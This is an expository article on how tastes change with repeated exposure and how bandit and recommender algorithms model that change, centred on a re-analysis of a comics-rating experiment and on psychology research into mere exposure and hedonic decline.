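# How human tastes change with exposure, and how to model the change for recommender systems and bandit algorithms

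## What recommender and bandit algorithms assume about taste

A recommender system is software that chooses which films, songs, news stories or products to show a person, based on records of what that person and many others have liked before. These systems influence much of what people consume every day. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, quote a 2015 figure from Netflix, whose recommender "influences choice for about 80% of hours streamed".

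Most of these systems assume that a person's taste is fixed and that more data will give a more exact estimate of it. Matrix factorisation, a standard method that Koren (2010) explains in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, gives every film a list of perhaps 20 to 200 numbers, one for each feature (the amount of action, say, or suitability for children). Every person gets a matching list, called a taste vector, of how much they like each feature. To predict a rating, the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The basic version fits one taste vector to all of a person's ratings, so it treats a rating from five years ago and one from last night as measurements of the same taste.

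People tire of songs they hear too often, and sometimes come to like a style they first found odd. If what a system shows today changes what a person will like tomorrow, the system is altering the tastes it is meant to measure. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, found signs of such change within half an hour. Two groups of readers saw the same comics in different orders and gave some of the series different average ratings.

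### The K-armed bandit

Researchers often study recommendation through a simple model called the K-armed bandit, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the model with K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round the algorithm picks, or pulls, one arm and receives a number called the reward, but it doesn't see the rewards the other arms would have given. In a recommender, an arm might be a genre and the reward a rating or a click. The algorithm has to divide its rounds between trying arms it knows little about and using the arm that looks best.

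The usual measure of performance is regret. If μ(a) is the mean reward of arm a, and M is the mean reward of the best arm, then after T rounds

R(T) = T × M − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)],

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the arms the algorithm pulled. Regret is what the best single arm would have earned if pulled every time, less what the algorithm's own choices were worth. A good algorithm keeps regret growing more slowly than T, so that the loss per round shrinks towards zero.

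All this rests on the fixed-taste assumption, or stationarity, that every pull of an arm draws its reward from the same distribution. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) also assumes that an arm's rewards are independent of the plays of the other arms. For a person, the first assumption rules out getting bored with comedy, and the second rules out enjoying comedy more after a run of grim news. The latter is an example of carryover, the effect of earlier items on the response to later ones.

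### How two standard algorithms choose

An upper-confidence-bound rule starts by trying each arm once. From then on it computes an index for each arm,

average reward so far + √(2 ln T / n),

where n is the number of times it has pulled that arm, and it pulls the arm with the highest index. The second term, the confidence radius, is large for an arm with few pulls. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there are 50 rounds. Arm A has averaged 0.70 over 20 pulls, arm B 0.60 over 5. The indices come to about 1.33 and 1.85, so the rule pulls B. If B still averages 0.60 after 20 pulls, its index has dropped to about 1.23 and the rule goes back to A. Slivkins proves that regret under this rule grows no faster than the order of √(KT log T).

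The proof relies on taste being fixed. Slivkins imagines a tape for each arm, with the rewards for its first pull, second pull and so on already written down, each drawn independently from the same distribution. The algorithm only decides when to read the next cell. No such tape can be written in advance for a reader who gets bored, because the tenth reward depends on how closely the first nine pulls followed one another. The average of past rewards may then be far from the expected reward of the next pull, however small the confidence radius is.

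Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, uses random draws instead of a bonus. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) begins with rewards that are either success or failure. The algorithm counts each arm's successes and failures, starting both counts at one. The counts define a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible success rate is. In every round the algorithm draws one rate at random from each arm's curve, pulls the arm with the highest draw, and adds one to that arm's success or failure count. In the tutorial's example, two arms have had a thousand trials each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third has had two successes in five trials. The algorithm then picks the first arm with probability 0.82, the third with 0.18, and the second practically never. Liu and colleagues replaced the two counts with nine for nine-point ratings,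 one for each score.

Because the counts only grow, each curve narrows around a long-run average. Russo and colleagues write that when success rates drift, the standard algorithm "pretends that the success probabilities are constant over time". They offer two fixes. One uses only the most recent rounds, and the other shrinks every count slightly towards its starting value in each round, so that old evidence fades. Both require the rates to change slowly compared with the time it takes to find a good arm, and neither accounts for changes caused by pulling an arm. Under the fading rule, the estimate for an arm that has not been pulled for a while becomes less certain, but the rule does not account for the possibility that the rest raised the arm's success rate.

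### Ten pulls with a reader who gets bored

A small example without noise shows how much this can matter. Arm A is worth 7 and arm B 6.5. Each arm's reward drops by 0.5 with every consecutive repeat and recovers fully after one round of rest. This is a crude version of satiation, which *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2021) models. Ten consecutive pulls of A earn 7, 6.5, 6 and so on down to 2.5.

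| How the ten pulls go | Total reward |
|---|---|
| B every time | 42.5 |
| A every time | 47.5 |
| Try each once, then always the higher average so far | 64.5 |
| Upper-confidence-bound rule | 67.0 |
| Alternate A and B | 67.5 |

Alternation is the best possible order because A can be fresh in at most five of the ten rounds and no other pull is worth more than 6.5. The best fixed arm, which is the usual benchmark, totals 20 less than alternation, so an algorithm could match the benchmark and still serve this reader badly.

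The algorithms in the third and fourth rows assume fixed taste and still do tolerably well, but for the wrong reason. The averaging rule keeps pulling A at 6 and then 5.5, when a fresh B would give 6.5, because A's earlier high scores keep its average up. The upper-confidence-bound rule (here in the version that Liu, Zhou and colleagues used, with the current round in place of T) switches often because its bonus is larger for the arm it has tried less. That happens to suit a bored reader, but the same switching would have reduced the reward if liking had grown with repetition.

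The standard definition of regret can mislead when rewards depend on past choices. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that it substitutes a different action at each round but leaves the earlier history unchanged. If the algorithm pulled A ten times, B is still fresh at whichever round it is substituted, so the calculated total for "always B" is 65, which is 17.5 more than the algorithm earned. Actually showing B ten times would earn only 42.5. Arora and colleagues propose policy regret, which compares the algorithm's reward with what the other sequence would have earned if rewards had reacted to that sequence.

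That corrects the comparison, but the benchmark can still be a weak one. Pulling A ten times has zero policy regret against the best single arm, yet it earns 20 less than alternating between arms. When rewards depend only on a limited number of recent actions, Arora and colleagues guarantee low policy regret against single arms by playing each chosen arm in a block and learning from the block's average. Such blocks are about the worst choice for a reader who tires of repeats. Liu and colleagues conclude that when preferences evolve, the benchmark should be an adaptive policy rather than the best fixed arm.

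### Change from outside and change from exposure

In the example, every change in reward comes from what the algorithm showed. Rewards can also change by themselves, as when a news story goes stale whether or not anyone has read it. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) writes the mean reward of an arm as μ(t, n), where t is the time and n is the number of earlier pulls. An arm is "restless" if its mean reward depends only on t, so that it changes regardless of exposure, and "rested" if it depends only on n, so that exposure causes the change.

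Their algorithm works for either kind of decline, and the kind doesn't have to be specified in advance. It averages the rewards from an arm's last pull, last two pulls, last three and so on, adds a confidence radius to each average, and uses the smallest result as the arm's index. This works if rewards never rise, because any average of an arm's past rewards is then at least as high as its next reward, apart from noise. When a reader's interest recovers after a rest, rewards do rise, so the guarantee does not extend to satiation.

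Problems that mix the two kinds of decline are even harder. If one arm decays with time and the other with use, it may be better to take the first arm now, even if it is currently the worse one, and save the other for later. Whether this is better depends on future declines. Seznec and colleagues prove that for any learning algorithm there is such a two-arm problem, with rewards between 0 and 1, on which the algorithm loses at least an eighth of a point per round on average. An algorithm designer therefore needs to know the cause of a change as well as its size.

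### Why a rating moves

A change in ratings is weaker evidence of a change in taste than it looks. Chen and colleagues write a film rating as the sum of four parts: the film's common appeal, how generously the person uses the scale, the personal match between person and film, and the noise of the occasion. Only the match is taste in the sense that matters here, and any of the four can differ from one month to the next. The main causes are these:

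- The person's liking has changed, through earlier exposure or some outside event. Preference dynamics, the rule by which liking changes over time, concern this cause alone.
- The person has found out what the item is like. Members of the film site MovieLens who guessed their ratings of unseen films missed by 0.61 stars on average, according to Chen and colleagues. Someone new to a comic strip may likewise rate it differently once they know its characters, with the same sense of humour as before.
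- The person is tired. Liu, Zhou and colleagues had people read fifty comics in a sitting and list boredom among the study's limitations. Tiredness pulls down ratings of everything, satiation only those of the repeated genre, but the two look alike if that genre always comes last.
- The person uses the scale differently. Koren notes that three stars can go from meaning "neutral" to meaning "dissatisfied", and that people rate films relative to others they rated around the same time. A four-star rating, according to an article on his work in Communications of the ACM, can mean "great" or merely "so-so", depending on the person's mood or on other films they have seen recently. In early 2004 the mean Netflix rating jumped from about 3.4 to above 3.6 stars, and it is hard to believe that subscribers all began enjoying films more at once.
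- The label covers a different item. Each arm in the comics study was a series, so its second pull brought a different comic from its first. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) treats a slot on a news page as an arm, and the article in the slot gives way to a new one at random times.
- Someone else in the household is using the account.

Some changes in ratings have no lasting cause. Chen and colleagues note from earlier research that the same person rates the same item differently on different occasions. *Tensor-based Collaborative Filtering With Smooth Ratings Scale* (2022) describes an experiment in which 212 people re-rated 40 films they had earlier placed in the middle of a five-point scale, and many changed their answers within a few weeks. A study of changing taste has to find change beyond this variation.

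### Ratings, choices and viewing time

Many platforms record clicks and minutes more often than ratings, since ratings are hard to collect. Users left 98.8% of the MovieLens prompts for a guess unanswered. A rating records how much someone enjoyed an item, while a choice depends on what else was on offer and what the person expected. Viewing time also depends on the item's length. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026), on short-video feeds, notes that watch time does not always reflect interest, and that surveys can reveal interest that watch time, likes and shares all miss.

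Stated preferences and behavior diverge to varying degrees. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated news interests of 698 users with what they clicked. The most-clicked category was among the stated interests for 77% of users, against 55% to 62% when the researchers shuffled the data. Clicks were therefore informative about stated interests, but not by a wide margin, and the full sets of stated and clicked categories overlapped by only about 23%. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) looked for this conflict within individuals. Participants scrolled through eight posts for a minute, and also divided ten coins among the posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that category one coin or none. An algorithm that learned from the scrolling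 would show such a person more low-quality news, even though they wanted little or none of it in their ideal feed.

### Fixed, random and adaptive sequences

Whether anyone can tell the causes of a change apart depends partly on how the items were ordered. In a fixed sequence, the experimenter sets the order in advance, and in a random sequence, chance determines it. The person's ratings don't affect the order in either case. In an adaptive sequence, an algorithm picks each item based on earlier feedback, as the upper-confidence-bound rule and Thompson sampling do.

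Adaptive sequences earn more reward. Slivkins shows that when tastes are fixed, an algorithm that explores on a preset schedule has a regret guarantee of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, while one that adapts has a guarantee of order √T. But the log from an adaptive algorithm can mislead someone looking for changes in taste. Suppose a person's liking for comedy is constant but their mood varies. They rate comedies highly one evening because they are in a good mood, the algorithm recommends more comedy, and their next ratings return to normal. In the log, their liking seems to fall with exposure.

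A fixed sequence avoids this trap because high ratings don't lead to more comics of the same kind. But each comic always appears at the same point, after the same predecessors, so the effects of its quality and its position are hard to separate within a single sequence. Liu and colleagues tested the assumption that tastes are fixed by comparing two fixed sequences, and they note that their study lacked a purely random sequence as a baseline.

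## The comics experiment: the same fifty comics in two orders

Liu and colleagues tested the fixed-taste assumption on people. Bandit theorists had already proposed several rules for changing rewards, some based on the number of pulls and others on the time since the last pull. But they had little evidence of how real readers behave over a short session. Public ratings data didn't help because they leave out the sequence of recommendations each person received. Liu and colleagues built a small recommender and hired people to use it through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks.

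### Five series, fifty ratings

The five arms were comic series from the website GoComics: Baldo (family), The Argyle Sweater (gags), The Born Loser (office life), and the political cartoons of Lisa Benson (conservative) and Nick Anderson (liberal). Liu and colleagues chose comics because comics are quick to read, and because they expected few people to have strong feelings about comics beforehand, whereas many do about music. The second reason applies less to the political cartoons, since many readers have strong feelings about politics.

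From each series, the researchers took the 60 most-liked comics published in 2018, shuffled them once and used that order for every reader. Each pull of a series' arm showed the next comic, so any two readers who had ten pulls of Baldo had read the same ten comics.

Participants first answered four survey questions about their age, how often they read comics, which genre they knew best and which they liked most. They then read fifty comics one at a time and rated each from 1 to 9. The website accepted no answer in the first ten seconds. The rating slider stayed transparent until the reader clicked it, so that no starting value could influence the rating. After each comic, participants answered a question to check attention, such as how many characters appeared in it. The session took less than half an hour and paid $7.50. Of the 360 people who finished, 316 passed the attention checks by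 answering at least 70% correctly. Liu and colleagues analysed only the data from those 316.

Readers were randomly assigned to conditions. Seventy-four picked each next series themselves, four bandit algorithms picked for another 164, and the remaining 78 got one of the two fixed sequences.

### CYCLE and REPEAT

Forty people read the comics in the CYCLE order, which went through the five series one comic at a time (family, gag, conservative, office, liberal) and repeated that rotation ten times. Another 38 read them in the REPEAT order, finishing all ten comics from one series before starting the next. Liu's doctoral thesis, *Human-Centered Machine Learning* (2023), has a chapter on the study and gives the order of the series in REPEAT as gag, family, conservative, office, liberal.

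Both groups read the same fifty comics. If the average liking for a series doesn't depend on what the reader has already seen, or on when in the session the series comes up, the two groups should give it the same average rating, apart from chance. For each series k, Liu and colleagues calculate

τ(k) = M(k, CYCLE) − M(k, REPEAT).

M is the mean of each person's ten ratings of the series, averaged over the people in the group. A positive τ means readers rated the series higher when other comics separated its instalments. A τ of zero would not prove that liking didn't change, because it could have changed by the same amount in both orders.

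The p-values come from a permutation test. If the order makes no difference, it doesn't matter which label, CYCLE or REPEAT, each of the 78 people has. The test shuffles the labels 10,000 times, keeping the group sizes at 40 and 38, and recalculates τ each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the observed one.

Running five tests makes a false alarm more likely than running one, so Liu and colleagues apply Holm's correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.1/5, the next smallest with 0.1/4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 10%.

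| Series | Gap, CYCLE minus REPEAT | Reported 95% interval | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political (liberal) | 0.57 | 0.30 to 0.84 | below 0.001 |
| Political (conservative) | 0.45 | 0.16 to 0.74 | 0.004 |
| Family | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.55 | 0.025 |
| Gag | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.37 | 0.275 |
| Office | 0.05 | −0.20 to 0.29 | 0.694 |

The first three series pass. At the stricter and more usual limit of 5%, the family series would fail, leaving only the two political ones. All the gaps are small on a nine-point scale. A gap of 0.57 is equivalent to CYCLE readers giving one extra point to just over half of the liberal cartoons. Over all fifty comics, the average rating was 6.33 in CYCLE and 6.03 in REPEAT.

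Liu and colleagues describe an effect of past pulls on liking as one of many possible causes of the gaps. Fatigue could be another, since the liberal cartoons filled the last ten places in REPEAT, when readers were probably most tired.

Two other explanations look less likely. A chance difference in the groups' politics would not produce the two largest gaps by itself. A few extra conservatives in CYCLE would have raised the ratings of Benson's cartoons and lowered those of Anderson's, but both were rated higher in CYCLE. The attention checks don't seem to have biased the comparison either. Each fixed sequence had a one-in-eight chance of being assigned, which would put 45 of the 360 finishers in each group, and the groups had 40 and 38.

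### How much fifty ratings from one person are worth

The intervals in the table are narrow for a study of this size, partly because of how Liu and colleagues calculated them. They used the bootstrap, which builds thousands of imitation data sets by drawing repeatedly from the real one. For each place in a sequence, they drew single ratings at random from those that real readers had given at that place, so an imitation reader's first rating might come from one person and the second from another.

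Drawing ratings one at a time treats the fifty ratings as independent pieces of evidence. But some people give sevens and eights to nearly everything, and others give fours and fives. If CYCLE happened to get more of the generous raters, its averages would be higher for all five series, whatever the order of the comics. An interval should allow for that kind of luck, but this method mostly averages it away.

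The readers' total scores suggest that the problem could be large. The reported intervals imply that single ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If each person's ratings were independent, nearly all CYCLE readers would have had totals between about 290 and 340. Liu and colleagues report a range of 216 to 417 for CYCLE and 201 to 427 for REPEAT.

They label these ranges as 95% confidence intervals for the average total, but the ranges are too wide for that. A total must lie between 50 and 450. Even if half of the CYCLE readers had scored 50 and the other half 450, the interval would extend only about 62 points on either side of the average, but the published one extends about 100. The ranges make more sense as ones that contain about 95% of individual totals.

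On that reading, a rough calculation is possible. A 95% range covers about 2 × 1.96 standard deviations. Dividing by this and by the fifty comics gives the standard deviation of readers' average ratings:

CYCLE: (417 − 216) / (2 × 1.96 × 50) ≈ 1.03

REPEAT: (427 − 201) / (2 × 1.96 × 50) ≈ 1.15

The standard error of the gap between the two groups is then

√(1.03²/40 + 1.15²/38) ≈ 0.25.

The overall gap of 0.30 is only 1.2 times this standard error. A 95% interval would run from about −0.19 to 0.78, and chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly a quarter of the time. If the published ranges are really the lowest and highest totals in each group, the standard error is about 0.23, which barely changes these results.

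For single series, 0.25 is probably too low. People should differ more in their ratings of one series than of all fifty comics, perhaps most of all for political cartoons, because averaging over five series evens out individual likes and dislikes. Even with 0.25, the p-value rises to about 0.02 for the liberal series, right at Holm's threshold, to about 0.07 for the conservative series, and to about 0.24 for the family series.

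The reported p-values are harder to explain. A test that shuffles people rather than individual ratings keeps each person's ratings together, so it should account for some people rating higher than others overall. Yet the p-values are close to those implied by the narrow intervals. The interval for the family series implies a standard error of 0.13, which for a gap of 0.29 gives a p-value of 0.025, the same as the reported figure. The same calculation gives p-values close to the reported ones for the other series.

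The code may have shuffled single ratings, or the published ranges may measure something other than the spread of totals. Liu and colleagues put their code and data online, so a rerun that keeps each person's ratings together when shuffling could settle the question. By the rough calculation, the comparison of all 78 readers is weak evidence that order matters, and the strongest evidence comes from the liberal cartoons.

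### Daily readers and everyone else

After the main test, Liu and colleagues split the readers into heavy readers, who read comics daily, and light readers, who read them less often. The CYCLE group had 17 heavy and 23 light readers, and the REPEAT group had 16 heavy and 22 light. The gap between the CYCLE and REPEAT groups went in opposite directions for heavy and light readers.

| Series | Heavy readers | Light readers |
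|---|---|---|
| Political (liberal) | −0.66 | 1.48 |
| Political (conservative) | −0.69 | 1.27 |
| Family | −0.39 | 0.78 |
| Gag | −0.56 | 0.64 |
| Office | −0.65 | 0.55 |
| Average | −0.59 | 0.94 |

Light readers liked every series more when the comics alternated, while heavy readers liked every series more when its comics appeared in a block. Liu and colleagues report that all ten differences are significant, using the same methods as before.

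The same rough calculation works for the subgroups if ratings vary as much within each one as in the full groups. Light readers have an average gap of 0.94, nearly three times its standard error of about 0.33. Heavy readers have a gap of −0.59, about one and a half times its standard error of about 0.38. The difference between the two gaps is 1.54 points, about three times its standard error. The result for light readers is therefore statistically stronger than the overall result, even though it comes from fewer people.

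That is possible because the overall gap averages two opposite gaps, so it depends on who happened to sign up. If about 62% of the readers had been heavy readers, instead of 42%, the average gap would have been close to zero. A researcher could then have concluded that order made no difference, even though it made a considerable difference to both kinds of reader.

One reason for caution is that Liu and colleagues made the split to understand a result they already had, and the survey allowed other splits, such as by age or favourite genre. Holm's correction accounts for testing five series within a group, but not for the choice of split. The agreement across all five series is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a few generous raters among the 23 light readers in CYCLE would have raised all five averages together.

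Among light readers, the gap between the two orders widened as the session went on. This counts against the explanation that one group happened to have more generous raters, since that group should have been ahead from the first comic. As light readers read more of a series, the trend lines for the two orders moved apart for every series except the family one. Among heavy readers, the gap stayed fairly steady. These trends are descriptive, though, and Liu and colleagues don't test them.

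They suggest that light readers may want variety because they are still exploring what they like, or that the two groups tire of a series at different rates. If the split is real, an algorithm would have to schedule the same comics differently for each group, because a single rule learned from all readers would serve at least one group badly.

### Totals, satisfaction and memory

Liu and colleagues also compared all seven conditions and present the results as exploratory. The four algorithms were the upper-confidence-bound rule, Thompson sampling, explore-then-commit and ε-greedy. Explore-then-commit shows the series in rotation for a set period, six comics in this experiment, and then stays with the one with the highest average. ε-greedy picks the series with the highest average nine times out of ten and a random one otherwise.

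| Condition | People | Average total (of 450) | Said the sequence captured their preferences | Remembered how they had rated comics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | 39 | 324.5 | 77% | 77% |
| Upper confidence bound | 40 | 323.7 | 75% | 70% |
| Self-selected | 74 | 319.4 | 81% | 71% |
| CYCLE | 40 | 316.5 | 78% | 69% |
| Thompson sampling | 44 | 312.4 | 73% | 70% |
| ε-greedy | 41 | 307.6 | 80% | 70% |
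| REPEAT | 38 | 301.6 | 63% | 58% |

The best condition beat the worst by only 23 points, or 0.46 per comic, which is less than twice the standard error of such a comparison. CYCLE, which ignored the ratings, scored higher than two of the algorithms that learned from them. Switching from REPEAT to CYCLE was associated with 47 more points for light readers and 30 fewer for heavy readers. If those figures are roughly right, the order of the comics mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

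Explore-then-commit had the highest total, which is a little surprising if repetition wears readers out. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the algorithm chooses a series based on one or two ratings and then shows only that series for the remaining 44 comics, but the formula in their appendix keeps updating the averages, which would allow a switch if ratings fell. Either way, many of its readers probably saw long runs of a single series. They may have minded the repetition less because they liked the series, whereas REPEAT gave everyone ten comics from every series, including their least favourite.

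The results are weak evidence of how good these algorithms are in general, partly because of how Liu and colleagues set them up. Their version of Thompson sampling draws a single imaginary rating for each series and picks the highest, whereas the standard version compares average rewards. A series that is only slightly better will often lose such a draw, so the algorithm would keep spreading its choices even if its estimates were perfect. The upper-confidence-bound rule explores too little, because its bonus is the one usually derived for rewards between 0 and 1 and counts for much less when added to averages on a scale from 1 to 9. Each algorithm also started from scratch with every reader, while a commercial recommender would start with what it had learned from other people.

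Readers' satisfaction did not closely follow their total ratings. Those who chose comics for themselves were the most likely to say that the sequence had captured their preferences, although two algorithms produced higher total ratings. ε-greedy ranked second on satisfaction but second to last on total ratings. Liu and colleagues take this as a reason to judge algorithms by more than total ratings.

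The satisfaction question may not measure much, however. In CYCLE, 31 of the 40 readers said that the sequence had captured their preferences well, even though it was not based on them. Only REPEAT differed clearly from self-selection, by 18 percentage points, with an interval from under 1 point to 35. Of the readers who had chosen their own comics, 72% said they would rather choose than have comics recommended, compared with 50% of those who had used the upper-confidence-bound rule.

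In the memory test, readers in every condition could tell comics they had read from ones they hadn't about nine times out of ten. They were worse at remembering whether they had rated a comic five or higher, and REPEAT readers were the worst. Liu and colleagues suggest that readers may be less attentive when they enjoy a session less, but the difference between REPEAT and self-selection was not significant in their own test.

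Guessing could also explain the result. The average rating was above six in every condition, so someone who remembered nothing and always answered "yes" would probably have been right more often than not. They would have been right less often in REPEAT, where ratings were lower.

### A random order, and later use of the method

Liu and colleagues list several limits besides boredom. Enjoyment is subjective, and a small effect is harder to see when comparing different people than when comparing each person with themselves. The comics in a series vary in quality, even after selection by number of likes, so it is debatable whether they should count as one arm. The study also had few participants compared with industry experiments.

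Based on the standard deviations estimated above, a new study would need about 210 readers for each order to have an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 0.30 at the 5% significance level. At $7.50 a person, both groups together would cost just over $3,000 before fees.

Liu and colleagues suggest adding a purely random sequence, in which each reader would sometimes see a series fresh and sometimes after several repeats. Researchers could then compare ratings from the same reader, so differences in how generously readers rate would cancel out.

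Their software already supports such a study. It has a web page for participants and a server that stores every rating and runs the algorithm. A new algorithm needs only two functions, one to choose the next arm and one to learn from the rating. A settings file sets the number of comics, the attention checks and the survey questions, and a researcher can replace the comics with other material. If a participant's connection drops, the session resumes where it stopped, which matters in a study of item order.

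No replication of the experiment appears to have been published. Liu's *Publications* page, with entries up to 2024, lists no second comics study. It does list a position paper by Dean, Dong, Jagadeesan and Liu, who call for mathematical models of how AI systems and their users shape each other, with content recommenders as their main case.

Related work has mostly relied on existing records and simulation. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026), which studies when a recommender should stop pushing unfamiliar items, uses public film and music logs and leaves user studies to future work. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) tests an algorithm on synthetic data and then in a simulation based on a workplace trial that aimed to get people to sit less. The trial was micro-randomised, meaning that participants are repeatedly assigned at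 random to receive a prompt or not. Of these designs, it is the closest to the random sequence that Liu and colleagues had in mind, though it used prompts to stand up instead of comics.

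## Laboratory evidence that repeated exposure raises or lowers liking

In the comics experiment, light readers preferred alternation and heavy readers preferred blocks, but Liu and colleagues could only suggest reasons for the difference. Psychologists have studied repetition in more tightly controlled experiments since the 1960s, usually by showing or playing the same thing several times and asking people how much they like it. Many of these experiments found that liking rises with repetition, while a separate body of research, much of it on consumers, found that it falls.

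### How liking rises

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, some as many as 25 times and others once, twice or not at all. People gave more positive ratings to words they had seen at least five times. Zajonc concluded that repeated exposure alone is enough to improve someone's attitude to a thing, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. *Examining the mere exposure effect in a marketing context* quotes a definition of mere exposure as exposure that "just makes the given stimulus accessible to the individual's perception".

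Nonsense words suit such experiments because nobody has met them before, so the experimenter controls every exposure. The same novelty makes the results hard to apply to recommenders, as Curmei, Haupt and colleagues point out in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022). Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of about 200 studies confirmed the effect, but much of the research used meaningless material.

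Curmei and colleagues consider work on advertising and audiovisual content more relevant. Their main example is an experiment by Hekkert and colleagues (2013), in which people repeatedly saw pictures of made-up but plausible products in various proportions. According to Curmei and colleagues, each further exposure raised attractiveness ratings by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

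The effect doesn't always appear. The Psychologist reports a study of faces that found no effect in younger or older adults, even after the researchers excluded participants who might not have looked at the photos properly. Both age groups did prefer younger faces to older ones, so the ratings were sensitive enough to detect some preferences.

*A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) combined 268 estimated curves from 81 articles and found an inverted U, with liking rising at first and falling later. The shape appeared for visual material but not for sounds, and for exposures shorter than ten seconds or longer than a minute. The paper describes the U by a positive slope and a negative quadratic term, and any curve with those terms eventually turns down. Fitting such a curve to liking that rises and then levels off can also produce those terms,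 with a peak beyond the largest number of exposures anyone received. The pooled curve is therefore better evidence that the gains shrink than that liking eventually falls.

### How liking falls

*The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline* (Galak and Redden, 2018) reviews the opposite result, hedonic decline, in which enjoyment falls with repeated exposure. The term is broader than satiation because it includes declines that don't recover with rest.

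Studies of decline often begin with something people already like. Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999) played people a 45-second sample of a favourite song 15 times in quick succession. Enjoyment had dropped noticeably after the sixth play, according to Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011), in *Is variety the spice of life?*. Curmei and colleagues collect several other measurements, all on 100-point scales:

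- Liking for a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute into it.
- Liking for paintings fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings.
- Liking for pictures from an image search fell by between 1.75 and 7.75 points over six ten-second viewings.
- Happiness with a sticker that students had chosen and stuck on an everyday object fell by 4.5 points in three days.

Ratings of the paintings fell by about 4% of the scale per viewing, while ratings of the products in Hekkert's experiment rose by about 3% of their scale. The scales and materials differ too much to compare the effects exactly, but neither effect is obviously small enough to ignore.

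Galak and Redden sort the causes of decline into physiological feedback (a full stomach, for example), changes in perception, and self-reflection (people's thoughts about what they have consumed). As an example of the last, Kim (2023), in *Multi-Unit Consumption Structure and Its Influence on Hedonic Decline*, describes an experiment in which everyone viewed a pleasing photo 20 times. The photo lost more of its appeal for participants whom the researchers had led to think of 20 as a lot than for those who thought it was a little. The number of past pulls, which many bandit models use, may therefore matter less than how much a person feels they have consumed.

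Liking also declines differently from person to person. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* (Galak, Kim and Redden, 2022) distinguishes a flat profile, a steady decline and a rapid drop. A person's profile for one stimulus helped to predict their profile for another, or for the same one later. Averaging across people hides these differences. If half of a group never gets bored and liking drops suddenly in the other half, at a different moment for each person, the group's average can still decline smoothly.

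### Familiarity against tedium

Two-process theories, which go back to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's work around 1970, could reconcile the two bodies of evidence. They hold that exposure makes a thing more familiar, which raises liking, but also more tedious, which lowers it. The gain from familiarity is largest at the start, when there is most to learn. Tedium builds up with each exposure but fades with rest.

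As a made-up example, suppose the first exposure adds 1 point of familiarity and each later one adds half as much as the one before. Every exposure also adds 0.3 points of tedium, and liking is familiarity minus tedium.

| Exposures so far | New item, no rests | Familiar item, no rests | New item, full rest before each exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.75 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.58 | 0.70 |
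| 2 | 0.90 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 1.67 |

The familiar item had three exposures long ago, so it starts with 1.75 points of familiarity and no tedium. The same rule therefore produces an inverted U in one case, a fall in another and a rise in a third. Zajonc used words that nobody knew, while Ratner and colleagues used favourite songs with few rests, so the theory predicts opposite results for them.

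The theory also predicts that people should tire of complex things more slowly, because there is more to learn about them. *The Mere Exposure Effect in the Domain of Haptics* (2012), a study of touch, cites earlier experiments that support this. Simple stimuli mostly became less pleasant as they became familiar, while highly complex ones became more pleasant.

Attention should speed up both processes, so that liking peaks after fewer exposures. *Liking and memory for musical stimuli as a function of exposure* (Szpunar and colleagues, 2004) reports three experiments with music. When people heard the music incidentally, their liking rose with the number of exposures. When they had to listen closely, their liking for the most lifelike music rose and then fell. This rise and fall was weaker or absent for less lifelike music.

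Kirby (2014), in *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, found in six experiments that liking grew more when people mentally rehearsed what they saw. This is hard to fit with a popular explanation of mere exposure, that people find familiar things easier to take in and mistake that ease for liking, which suggests that too much thought would spoil the effect. The material was letters, invented words and abstract images, so rehearsal may have helped people learn it before they got bored.

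Montoya and colleagues conclude that no existing model adequately accounts for their findings. Two-process theories are open to this criticism because they predict an inverted U for sounds as well as for pictures. The results of Szpunar and colleagues suggest that a pooled analysis could miss the fall in liking for sounds if it includes studies of background listening or artificial music. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, also report an inverted U for new music on the streaming service Deezer. A deeper problem is that two-process theories can fit almost any curve once the data are known, by assuming suitable rates of learning and boredom. A recommender would need to know those rates in advance to predict the next rating.

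### Gaps between exposures

A recommender can choose how long to wait before showing another comic from the same series, though it can't make the comic more complex. Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein tested the effect of waiting with 106 people from an online panel. Each person chose three favourites from a list of 21 pop, rock and country songs. Some then heard their top song nine times, and others heard nine plays drawn from all three favourites in random order. In each group, some people heard the nine plays back to back and others waited a minute between plays.

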